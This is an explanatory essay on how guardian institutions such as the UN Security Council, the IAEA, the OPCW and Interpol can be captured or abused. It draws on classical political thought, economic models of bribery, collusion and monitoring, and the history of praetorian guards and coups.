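# Who Guards the Guardians: Capture and Abuse of Global Security Institutions

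## Why a protector needs watching

Societies give special powers to guardians, bodies whose job is to prevent a grave harm. A city hires guards, a republic raises an army, and since the Second World War states have built weapons inspectorates, a worldwide police network and a council with authority over war and peace. The powers that let a guardian stop a war or find a hidden weapons programme also let the people who run it spy, coerce, take bribes or seize the state. Most guardians therefore have an overseer, a person or body that checks them, but the overseer also holds power and may need to be checked too.

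### From Juvenal to Madison

The question usually quoted about this problem, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes from a passage about adultery in the sixth satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet who wrote around the year 100. Friends advise a husband to bolt the door and keep his wife in, and the speaker answers that the guards can't be trusted either, because she will plan ahead and start with them. Editors dispute whether Juvenal wrote the lines. In a longer version, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep quiet about the wife's affairs in exchange for sex. The passage is misogynistic, but it shows how posting a guard can create a new risk, since the husband gives someone access to his wife and the chance to profit from keeping her secrets.

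If a second guard watches the first, the second needs watching too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", though he thought the chain of guards could end, for instance with voters.

Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal's line with a more trusting one from Plato's *Republic*. Socrates says that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and not know where on earth he is, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Out of context, this is a claim that good guardians need no guarding, and much of the surrounding text is about how to produce such guardians. Socrates would test candidates from childhood with toil, fear and pleasure, and promote only those who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city.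 Even then, he worries about the city's soldiers, whom he compares to sheepdogs that hunger or bad training might turn against the flock. When Glaucon insists that their education will prevent this, Socrates declines to affirm it and adds material rules: no private property beyond necessities, no house or storeroom closed to anyone who wishes to enter, a wage that leaves no yearly surplus, and no gold or silver. If guardians came to own land and money, they would become the citizens' "enemies and masters". So Plato trusts his guardians only after removing most of what a briber could offer them, and the open houses allow a form of inspection. The rulers also watch the soldiers, but nobody in the scheme has the power to stop the rulers.

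In *The Histories*, Polybius relied more on how a government was arranged than on the character of the people who ran it. He was a Greek statesman who came to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC, got to know its leading men, and wanted to explain how the city had conquered nearly the whole known world in under fifty-three years. He found the main cause in its constitution. He argued that every simple constitution contains the vice that will ruin it, as iron contains rust. Kingship turns into despotism, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into the rule of violence. Rome had mixed all three. A consul on campaign had almost unlimited command over his soldiers, like a king, but the senate controlled his army's grain, clothing and pay and could replace him when his year ran out. The people ratified or rejected his treaties, and he had to account to them for his conduct when he left office. A single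 tribune, a magistrate bound to follow the people's wishes, could halt the senate's business. Ordinary citizens in turn had reason to be careful of the senate, because it controlled the public contracts on which many of them lived and supplied the judges for the larger civil cases.

Polybius thought these checks did not weaken Rome. In his account, the three parts of the state competed to help when a foreign enemy threatened, and in peacetime, when one of them grew overbearing, the others blocked it. That is a very hopeful view, and even Polybius expected the Roman state to decay some day. The check on the consul worked only while soldiers looked to the senate for their reward rather than to their general. It failed about thirty years after Polybius died, when Sulla marched his legions on Rome.

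Polybius had balanced social orders against one another, but in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) Montesquieu separated the functions of making laws, executing them, and judging crimes and disputes. He thought experience constantly showed that everyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go, so that even virtue needs limits. His remedy was to arrange government so that "power should be a check to power". A body that both makes and executes the laws, he argued, can write tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over the citizen's life and liberty, and a judge who commands the executive's force can act with violence. Montesquieu wrote that there would be an end of everything if one person or body held all three powers.

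Officials need a motive to defend a separation of powers that exists on paper. James Madison (1788) supplied one in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay supporting the proposed United States constitution: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that officials in each department need the legal means to resist the others and a personal stake in doing so. Members of one department should therefore have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of another's, so that a judge, for example, loses nothing by ruling against a president. Madison wrote that the designers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He regarded elections as the primary control and other safeguards as "auxiliary precautions".

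International guardians lack the primary control on government, because no world electorate can vote out a bad inspector. The member governments that appoint a guardian's leaders and fund its work are also the ones it is supposed to restrain. Madison considered protecting the weak through an authority independent of society, but he judged that protection precarious, since the authority might side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. A fully independent international guardian would run that risk, while one with no independence would serve whichever states control it.

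### Four global guardians

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may investigate disputes, declare a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and authorise force. Every member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Each permanent member can veto any substantive decision.

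The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to account for nuclear material and check that states do not divert it to military purposes. Under the IAEA's Statute, its Director General answers to a Board of Governors, which now has 35 member countries. The outgoing Board designates some of these countries for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the others.

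Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify on site what its 193 member states declare about their chemical weapons and sensitive chemicals, according to the think tank FDD (2021). Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a conference of all members controls the budget, chooses the Director-General and elects the 41-state Executive Council.

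Interpol passes information and requests among the police forces of 196 countries. These include "red notices", which ask police everywhere to find a wanted person and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol's staff cannot arrest anyone. Each member country has one vote in the General Assembly, which elects Interpol's president and Executive Committee and appoints the Secretary General, who runs the organisation day to day.

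### Detecting, judging and enforcing

A guardian detects possible harms, judges whether they break the rules, and enforces its judgments. An abuser can exploit each of these functions in a different way.

Inspectors learn secrets while looking for violations. Where IAEA safeguards apply, the agency's Statute gives inspectors access at all times to all the places and data they need, and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material. A foreign intelligence service or a commercial rival would pay well for that access, so the Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from outside the agency. An inspector can also abuse the position by choosing not to look for violations.

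Someone who abuses the power to judge can declare an innocent party guilty, or clear a guilty one, without using weapons. A loosely defined offence makes this easier. Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, for example, requires the Security Council to determine whether a threat to the peace exists but does not define such a threat.

Enforcement powers are the most obviously tempting to abuse, because sanctions, arrests and bombs work just as well on innocent people. Troops can also turn on the population they protect, as Plato feared guardians might, like dogs that attack the sheep they guard.

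On paper, the UN Security Council can investigate disputes under Article 34 of the Charter, determine threats to peace under Article 39, and impose sanctions or use force under Articles 41 and 42. Combining these powers in one body conflicts with Montesquieu's argument for the separation of powers. In practice, the Council has no army and depends on member states for troops, so those states can limit its use of force by withholding them.

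The nuclear arrangement separates inspecting from judging. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The Board judges it and must report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance and recall material, and the conference of members can suspend an offender's privileges. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Inspectors had been unable to reach key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Tehran rejected its legal basis.

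Montesquieu's separation is visible there, but Madison's much less so, because the judge and the enforcer were separate institutions that took instructions in part from the same governments. The United States, Britain and France, which sponsored the Board's resolution together with Germany, also have permanent seats on the Council that received it.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, also separates detection from judgment. Its Technical Secretariat inspects, and its *Executive Council* page describes that council of states as the main forum for resolving concerns about alleged chemical attacks and challenge inspections (visits that one member demands of another). Interpol divides the work between countries. One government makes the accusation and police in another make the arrest, so an official who can get a false accusation into the system can have people arrested in countries where he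 has no authority.

### Five failures

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the ways a protector can fail. Suppose states create an agency with the right to search any laboratory on earth for engineered pathogens, and give it a small armed unit to close dangerous laboratories.

In an insider seizure, people who already work within a guardian take over its powers or the state it protects. The agency's director, for example, might use the armed unit to stay in office after his term ends. He already has the keys and codes, and his staff are used to obeying him.

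Mission creep, the spread of a power to purposes it was not granted for, can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Inspectors who are already in a building might start looking for illegal drugs, then for unlicensed software, then for dissidents' pamphlets. Each extension can be reasonably justified, and it is hard to say at which step someone should have refused.

Corruption is the sale of a guardian's decisions for private gain, as when an inspector warns a laboratory of next week's visit in exchange for money or a job. Juvenal had this kind of case in mind when he asked who guards the guardians. Both parties know they are cheating and have something to hide, so there is at least something for an investigator to find.

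A guardian is captured when its decisions steadily shift toward the interests or beliefs of one group. Ideological capture works through belief. If all of an agency's scientists come from one school of thought, they may treat a whole field of harmless research as a threat, or approve a dangerous one because their friends work in it. Because they are sincere, an investigator will find nothing in their bank accounts, and asking them whether they are biased will not help much either.

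The last failure is loss of accountability, in which outsiders can no longer find out what the guardian did and why, or hold it responsible. The agency might classify its inspection reports and give its overseers only summaries written by its own staff. It may still be doing excellent work, but its funders cannot tell, and the other four failures can then go on for years. The IAEA's Statute provides a modest safeguard by requiring inspectors to examine the Agency's own handling of nuclear material as well as that of states. However, those inspectors work under the Director General, whose operations they are examining.

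### Why preventing catastrophe makes it harder

All of this is also true of a city's restaurant inspectors, but guardians against catastrophe are harder to oversee because of the nature of the harm they are meant to prevent.

A protector needs watching partly because its work is urgent. Most checks make officials wait for a vote, a court or a second opinion, and when a missile is being fuelled, the delay may do more harm than the abuse it would prevent. The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace "to ensure prompt and effective action". The guardian often decides whether there is an emergency, and therefore how much time there is for checks.

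Secrecy also has legitimate uses. Surprise inspections work only if the site isn't warned, and a public list of unguarded sites would help attackers. An overseer therefore often sees only what the guardian chooses to show, and cannot easily tell whether releasing a file would endanger the public or just embarrass the director.

The rarity of catastrophes also makes it hard to judge a guardian by its record. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of striking each year under a useless guardian and a 1 per cent chance under a good one. The probability of twenty quiet years is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, under the useless guardian and 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, under the good one, so a clean record of that length hardly tells them apart. It would take some 227 quiet years for the record to favour the good guardian by ten to one. Voters can punish a mayor for potholes because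 they can see them, but a guardian's success looks the same as luck or a threat that never existed, so a useless agency can take credit for the calm and a good one can lose its budget because nothing happened.

Finally, some mistakes cannot be undone. Polybius's consul gave his account after the campaign, and courts and elections also judge officials after they have acted. Later review is adequate when the damage is bearable and the next officeholder can learn from it, but it is little use after a nuclear war that inspectors failed to prevent or an invasion that a council authorised on a false finding. The check on such decisions has to come before the guardian acts, which is when the guardian can most plausibly claim that there is no time for one.

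## Models of overseers who can be bribed

A restaurant owner who hires a cashier faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The owner (the principal) wants the cashier (the agent) to act in her interest but can't see everything he does. She can hire a monitor to watch him, but the monitor will then know things about the cashier that she doesn't, and the cashier can bribe him not to report them.

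Guardians fill two of these three roles. A weapons inspectorate is the monitor when it checks a state on behalf of other governments, and the agent when an overseer checks the inspectorate. Economists' findings about corrupt foremen and police officers therefore apply at both levels.

### What honesty costs

The simplest remedy for bribery is to give officers jobs they would hate to lose. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) works out how valuable the job must be to deter bribery.

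Let w be the value of the job to the officer, v the value of the next best job he could get, b the bribe, and p the probability that someone detects the bribe. Suppose that detection costs him the job but that he keeps the money. An honest officer has w. A corrupt one has b for certain, plus w with probability 1 − p and v with probability p. Honesty is at least as attractive when

w ≥ b + (1 − p)w + pv,

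which rearranges to

w − v ≥ b/p.

If the bribe (b) is 100,000 and the chance of detection (p) is one in five, the job must be worth 500,000 more than the alternative to deter an officer from taking the bribe. A corrupt officer loses 0.2 × 500,000 = 100,000 on average, which equals the bribe. If the authorities also confiscate the bribe, the required premium drops to b(1 − p)/p, or 400,000. Olken (2017) derives this second version in *Corruption Lecture*, for economics students at MIT. If the values of the job (w) and the alternative (v) cover whole careers, 500,000 might mean an extra 25,000 a year for twenty years, ignoring interest. An officer a year from retirement has much less to lose, so the same salary deters him less.

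A premium of this size makes the post valuable, so Becker and Stigler suggested that the state could sell it for the value of the premium, leaving officers with ordinary pay overall. In theory, the state could then audit very rarely, set a huge premium, and get honest officers for almost nothing. But Olken points out that a state that has collected large entry fees has a reason to fire officers who did nothing wrong, and the scheme does not protect them.

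The evidence Olken reviews partly fits the theory. When Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in its hospitals in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 per cent, then rose by 5 percentage points as monitoring eased. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers got detectably lower prices only in that later period. That makes some sense, since high pay deters nobody when there are no audits and adds little when audits are very common.

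Olken's field experiment in Indonesia raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4 to 100 per cent. The share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28 to 19 per cent. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which would not convict anyone. So the p in the formula has to be the chance of punishment, which can stay low even when an audit is certain. Relatives of village officials and project heads also got more of the paid work in audited villages. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, also found more widely that corruption responds to incentives, but that the effects of a policy often fade as officials find other ways to benefit.

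The bribe could also be control of the institution. A director who tries to take over his agency loses the prize if someone stops him, so the milder formula, b(1 − p)/p, applies. If control is worth 10 billion to him and the chance of being stopped is one in five, the premium has to be 40 billion. To keep the premium at 500,000, the institution would have to stop 99.995 per cent of attempts.

Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that somebody can still dismiss him. Once he controls the agency, he also controls its personnel office, and exposure does him no harm. So p should include only detection by someone with the power to stop him. The threat of prison adds to what he stands to lose only if he fails, since a successful usurper doesn't serve the sentence. Good pay is therefore a sensible way to discourage inspectors from selling the dates of their visits, but it does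 almost nothing to prevent a coup.

### The deal between monitor and suspect

Becker and Stigler's formula takes the probability of detection as given. In practice, the person doing the detecting might take bribes too. Tirole (1985) modeled this possibility in a three-tier hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. His working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, was published in 1986 and became a standard reference on collusion.

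In his running example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty, but can understate the number.

If the engineer and the worker cannot secretly pay each other, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. She then learns everything the engineer knows, and it costs her only his wage.

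Secret payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose a bad report costs the worker 1,000 and the engineer earns the same whatever he writes. If the worker slips him 200 for a good report, both are better off. Offering the engineer a bonus for reporting faults doesn't help, because the two men can add up what they would receive together under each possible report, choose the one that brings in the most, and split the money, whatever the condition of the parts. In this example the reports are worthless whatever the owner pays for them, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

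Tirole thought supervision could sometimes be useful. If the principal can eventually observe some outcome that depends on the agent's work, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it and give him a reason to be strict. Collusion also stops mattering if the principal can see the final monetary result and the supervisor is indifferent to risk and willing to take all the gains and losses himself. Neither solution helps much when the supervisor's job is to prevent a catastrophe, because pay tied to years without one would mostly reward luck, and no inspector can personally bear the losses from a nuclear war.

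Tirole thought most side payments were not made in money. He cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get reliable information out of foremen, who mostly sided with their workers. People who will work together for years can repay each other in favours. Tirole concluded that long relationships help collusion, and he thought this explained why organisations use outside consultants and governments rotate civil servants between posts. He also expected organisations to constrain supervisors with impersonal rules, which waste some of what a supervisor knows but give him less to offer in return for a bribe.

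A monitor can also take a bribe in advance not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this kind of deal. Such a deal is probably harder to expose, because an inspector who did not inspect hasn't written anything false.

Tirole's model assumes that the principal wants the truth and is independent of the people under inspection, which is its weakest assumption when applied to a global body. The governments on the IAEA's Board, which receives inspectors' reports, have nuclear programmes or allies that do, so some may hope that the inspectors find nothing.

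### Guards in a circle

If each monitor needs another, arranging them in a ring might avoid an endless chain. Hurwicz imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth.

Hurwicz's circle works if watching a guard makes him truthful, and the main difficulty is meeting that condition. Suppose guard 1 steals a coin and guard 2 catches him. Guard 2 can report the theft or take half the coin. Guard 3 ought to expose guard 2 for keeping quiet, but guard 1 reviews guard 3 and can promise him a clean review in return for his silence. Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that the circle gives each monitor indirect control over his own monitor, which invites collusion.

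Hurwicz treated the circle as a special case and had other reasons for optimism. He believed that some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He also thought that ambition, like ethics, could lead people to act against corruption. In one case he described, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then organised a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. These officials were unelected, but the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

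This is an example of what Madison called ambition counteracting ambition. It worked because the officials were outside the chain of payments and had more to gain by breaking it than by joining it. Few people in global institutions are in that position. The same states often sit on several of the bodies meant to check one another, as with the IAEA's Board and the Security Council, so there are fewer independent overseers than there appear to be.

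### Testing the monitor with planted violations

A monitor may not check even when nobody bribes him. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version 2012) starts with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. If Ann pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for finding no mismatch, he will report that the cash matches, again without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

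In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting.

The formal version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk with probability 1 − μ. Watching Friday costs Robinson effort worth 1. The owner pays Robinson 1/μ for reporting work when she had ordered work, 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when she had ordered shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If Robinson watches, he always gets the answer right, and his expected pay is

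μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2,

which leaves 1 after the effort. If he rests and always reports "work", he expects μ × 1/μ = 1, and he expects the same if he always reports "shirking". Watching is therefore as good as guessing, and slightly higher payments make it better.

The scheme gets expensive as planted violations become rare. If the owner orders shirking one day in a hundred, she has to pay 100 for catching it, compared with about 1 for a correct report on a normal day. At one day in ten thousand, the reward is 10,000. Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits, so the owner has to plant violations more often. These violations can be harmless, though. For example, Friday could change the colour of his socks on certain days, and Robinson would have to notice.

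Many organisations already test guards with staged threats and temptations. According to Rahman, the United States Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by putting images of bombs on their screens and by smuggling weapons past them. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they returned the full amount. New York's internal investigators also had honest officers join corruption rings. There were few of these informants, but no officer could be sure which of his partners was one, which made side deals riskier for everyone.

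The contract works only if Friday keeps his orders secret, because if he tells Robinson, both can stop making an effort and still collect. Rahman notes that they have no positive reason to share the secret, but that offers little protection if they are friends. The principal must also be honest. Rahman shows that Friday could not run the scheme himself, since he would ignore his own secret instruction to avoid paying Robinson.

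The assumption most likely to fail for a global body is that the principal is trustworthy. Testing nuclear inspectors in this way would require hiding undeclared material in a cooperating country, whose government would know about the test and might warn the inspectors. Governments on the agency's board would be in Friday's position, setting tests for the people who inspect them. An official authorized to plant false evidence could frame a state or explain away a real discovery as a test. These dangers are small when testing baggage screeners, because the Transportation Security Administration gains nothing when a bomb gets through.

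### A chain with nobody at the top

Strulovici removed the trusted principal from the model and asked whether a chain of selfish monitors could keep itself honest. He found that, under fairly mild conditions, it could not.

In his model, a person may commit a crime, and monitor 1 chooses whether to make the effort to investigate. If the person is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ. Monitor 1 then either accuses the person, with or without proof, or says that he found nothing. An accusation earns him a reward and brings the accused a penalty. Monitor 2 then checks whether monitor 1 had proof, monitor 3 checks monitor 2, and so on for as long as each one accuses the one before. Any monitor who catches the previous one can offer to hide the discovery for money. Nobody in the chain has ethical motives.

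A monitor's reward for reporting a culprit must be at least as large as the culprit's penalty, or the culprit can bribe him to stay silent. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. To deter this, the expected penalty for a baseless accusation must be at least as large as the reward.

Suppose someone who makes a baseless accusation is punished with probability 0.8. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least 1.25 times the accuser's reward, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The next monitor, who might catch the accuser and take a bribe to stay silent, needs a reward at least as large as that penalty. So each reward has to be at least 25 per cent larger than the one before. A reward that starts at 100,000 passes 8 million after twenty steps and 750 million after forty. Rewards grow more slowly if punishment is more likely, but they keep growing as long as investigations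 sometimes fail.

Any society can pay only so much, so honest investigation stops at the point in the chain where the necessary reward exceeds that limit. The monitor just before that point knows that nobody will really check his work, so he has no reason to investigate either. The same is true of the monitor before him, and so on back to the first. A chain that ends after ten monitors fails in the same way, because nobody watches the tenth. Strulovici proves that, with imperfect detection and bounded rewards, no monitor at any level investigates truthfully in an equilibrium free of collusion. Where rewards are too low to prevent collusion, monitors conceal everything they find, and the only accusations anyone hears are false.

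The result doesn't apply if investigations always succeed. In the main model, only monitors who make accusations are checked. Strulovici also sketches a version in which monitors who report nothing are checked too. In that version, the impossibility holds only if detection is so poor that the chance of catching a baseless accuser and the chance of catching a monitor who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 1. A body with very good forensic methods might therefore escape the impossibility. He also grants that putting several monitors at each level may make side deals harder. The argument also depends on the first monitor reasoning backwards through what could be a very long chain, which real inspectors may not do.

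Bounded rewards are a safe assumption for any global body, since none has an unlimited budget and the prize for corrupting one may be larger than its budget. The assumption that nobody has ethical motives is, fortunately, the most likely to be false. Strulovici takes the theorem as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. One monitor who would report the truth whatever the bribe ends the chain, because everyone below him then has a real chance of being caught. Hurwicz gave this job to his intervenors.

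Neither economist explains how to find such people or keep them in place. A corrupt faction that learns which monitor won't take money can have him transferred. Ethics can also weaken oversight, because an inspector who would refuse any bribe might still soften a report out of loyalty to his country.

### Protecting informants by responding less sharply

A corrupt official can silence monitors by bribing them, but also by threatening to ruin the career of anyone who reports him, or worse. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies how a principal should respond to reports when the accused can retaliate.

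The obvious policy, investigating every official whom an informant calls corrupt and nobody else, lets a corrupt official silence the informant. Because an investigation would prove that the informant talked, the official can threaten severe retaliation if one ever comes. The informant stays quiet, no investigation comes, and the official never has to carry out a threat that might have hurt him too.

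The remedy is to investigate some officials whom informants have called clean, and perhaps to leave some accused officials alone. An investigation then no longer proves that anyone complained. Silence also protects the informant less, because the official might be investigated and retaliate anyway. The official will sometimes have to carry out his threat against an informant who obeyed him, which makes the threat more burdensome for him. The ratio of the investigation rate after an accusation to the rate after a clean report must not be too high, or the official can easily silence the informant.

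In one of their worked examples, the best policy is to investigate about 50 per cent of officials after a complaint and about 5 per cent after a clean report. The official stays honest under this policy, so the investigations fall on honest officials, but they are needed to keep the informant's reports believable. How many are needed after clean reports depends on how much the official loses by taking revenge. If he lost a twentieth as much, the same equations would require investigations after about 28 per cent of clean reports. When he loses almost nothing, the two rates have to be nearly equal, and investigators can hardly use the reports to decide whom to investigate. A government that can jail a scientist for talking to foreign inspectors is close to that case.

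In the model, a lack of complaints could mean either that officials are honest or that informants are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention eBay, where 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive when buyers and sellers could retaliate against each other's ratings. They also cite Ensminger's suggestion that Kenyan communities kept quiet about blatant corruption in a World Bank project for fear of losing future projects. They advise bringing the rates of investigation with and without a complaint closer together until people start to complain, then raising both in proportion until complaints fall. If the rates rise from 5 per cent without a complaint and 25 per cent with one to 10 and 50 per cent, and complaints drop, that is evidence that corruption fell, because the informants' protection hasn't changed.

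This protection has drawbacks. It also covers malicious informants, and greater deniability can help them make false accusations. If investigations hurt innocent officials too, frequent investigations can make honesty less worthwhile, because an official who expects to be hurt either way may decide to take the bribe.

The model assumes that the principal can publicly commit to these odds and stick to them. A council of governments that votes case by case would find this hard, because its members would have to let some serious complaints go and open investigations into allies whom nobody had accused. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into how complaints are recorded. The informant privately chooses one of two lotteries, one more likely to trigger an investigation, and the office records only the result. A mole in the office could not identify the informant, because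 the records would not show which lottery he chose.

Random triggers suit inspections better than sanctions or air strikes. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and annoys the host, so an inspectorate could plausibly visit some sites that nobody has complained about to protect the people who do complain. Sanctions or air strikes on a country chosen partly by lottery would be indefensible, so a guardian with those powers would need firmer evidence before using them.

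## Guards who seize power

Good pay does little to stop insiders from seizing power. Rulers have faced this risk for as long as they have had bodyguards, and their experience is the best evidence on how such seizures happen and what prevents them.

### From bodyguard to kingmaker

Bodyguards are the armed people closest to a ruler. They know where he sleeps and who is with him, and they control who goes in and which messages come out. If they turn on him, people outside may not know for hours whether he is giving orders or is a prisoner. A general on the frontier may have many more soldiers, but he needs weeks to reach the capital, and the ruler will probably hear he is coming.

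The Praetorian Guard protected the emperors of Rome and lived in a camp at the edge of the city. In AD 41 some of its officers killed the emperor Caligula. While the senate debated whether to restore the republic, the guards took Caligula's uncle Claudius to their camp and made him emperor. Claudius paid each of them 15,000 sesterces.

Pertinax, an elderly general who became emperor at the start of AD 193, promised the guards 12,000 sesterces each, but he also tried to restore discipline, which they resented. On 28 March about two hundred of them marched into the palace with drawn swords. Cassius Dio, a senator who was in Rome at the time, thought Pertinax could have used the night watch and the cavalry to kill them. Pertinax went out to reason with them instead. They were ashamed and put away their swords, but then one man ran forward and struck him, and the others joined in.

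Two men bid for the throne at the guards' camp. Sulpicianus, the dead emperor's father-in-law, made his offers from inside, and Didius Julianus, a rich senator, made his from outside the gate. The price had gradually risen to 20,000 sesterces per guard when Julianus raised it to 25,000, shouting the figure and holding up his fingers. The guards let him in and then escorted him to the senate, which confirmed him as emperor.

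The guards could not defend the throne they had sold, because the frontier armies had no reason to accept the sale. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus lost his supporters and was killed after 66 days in power. Severus told the guards to come out and meet him unarmed, surrounded them with his legions and banished them from the city. He then refilled the Guard with his own soldiers, who were loyal to him but just as close to the emperor as the old guards had been. In 217 one of their commanders, Macrinus, arranged the murder of Severus's son Caracalla and took the throne himself.

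The Ottoman sultans tried to secure loyalty by choosing recruits who had no other ties. Beginning in the fourteenth century, they took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as an elite infantry, the Janissaries. Early rules barred these soldiers from marrying or trading, somewhat as Plato barred his guardians from owning property. The rules eroded, and by the seventeenth century many Janissaries had families, businesses and privileges to protect. In 1622 they overthrew Osman II, whom they suspected of planning a new army to replace them. Selim III built such an army, and in 1807 a revolt that the Janissaries supported drove him from the throne. His cousin Mahmud II first put his own supporters in command of the Janissaries and strengthened the artillery. When the corps mutinied in June 1826, his gunners shelled its barracks. Thousands of Janissaries died,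 and Mahmud abolished the corps.

A ruler who wants to disarm his guards is in most danger after they learn of his plan and before he is strong enough to carry it out. Septimius Severus gave the Praetorian Guard little time to react by disarming them at the same parade where they learned of his plan. Mahmud II waited until he had been on the throne for eighteen years before he moved against the Janissaries.

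### Joining the side that will win

A few hundred guards can capture a palace, but to hold the country they need the other soldiers to join them or stay in barracks. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines how plotters achieve this, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Both sides want to rule the country, not wreck it, so few officers will fight to the end. An officer who picks the losing side may go to prison or die. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, notes that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they thought would win, to protect themselves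 and their soldiers.

An invented example shows how weak loyalty can be in this situation. Suppose an officer thinks that a coup will succeed with probability q. Being on the losing side would cost him 100, and standing by a government he likes is worth 5 to him. On average, backing the government gives him 5 − 100q and backing the coup gives him −100(1 − q). The coup is the better choice when

−100(1 − q) > 5 − 100q,

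which means q > 0.525. So an officer who prefers the government will desert it once he gives the coup a slightly better than even chance. His desertion makes the coup more likely to succeed, and other officers then have more reason to desert too. Something similar may have happened in Pertinax's palace, where the guards hesitated together until one of them attacked.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize the main radio station, and Singh would advise them to spend little time on their grievances and announce that the whole army has already joined. Even if the announcement is false, it may become true because officers believe it. The stronger side can also lose because of expectations. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops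 were deserting. The plotters began to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

Senior officers are better placed to create these expectations because they have the connections and authority to speak for the army. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leading plotters belonged to the political elite. Officers in the elite, including heads of republican guards, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for other officers.

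Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some generals were inclined to side with them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases weaken Singh's advice about broadcasts more than his theory, because the emperor's order and Erdoğan's call probably worked partly by changing what soldiers expected other soldiers to do.

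### Giving some soldiers a reason to resist

Rulers can make it harder for a coup to gather support by counterbalancing, which means setting up rival armed forces outside the regular chain of command. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) discussed her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, which draws on data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced.

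To find out why, she examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, her evidence mainly supported the explanation that members of a rival force expect to suffer under a new regime. A coup leader can promise to keep the presidential guard, but the guards have little reason to believe him, because once in power he has good reason to disband a force that the old ruler built to stop people like him. She found much less support for another possible explanation, that the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and so find it hard to plot together.

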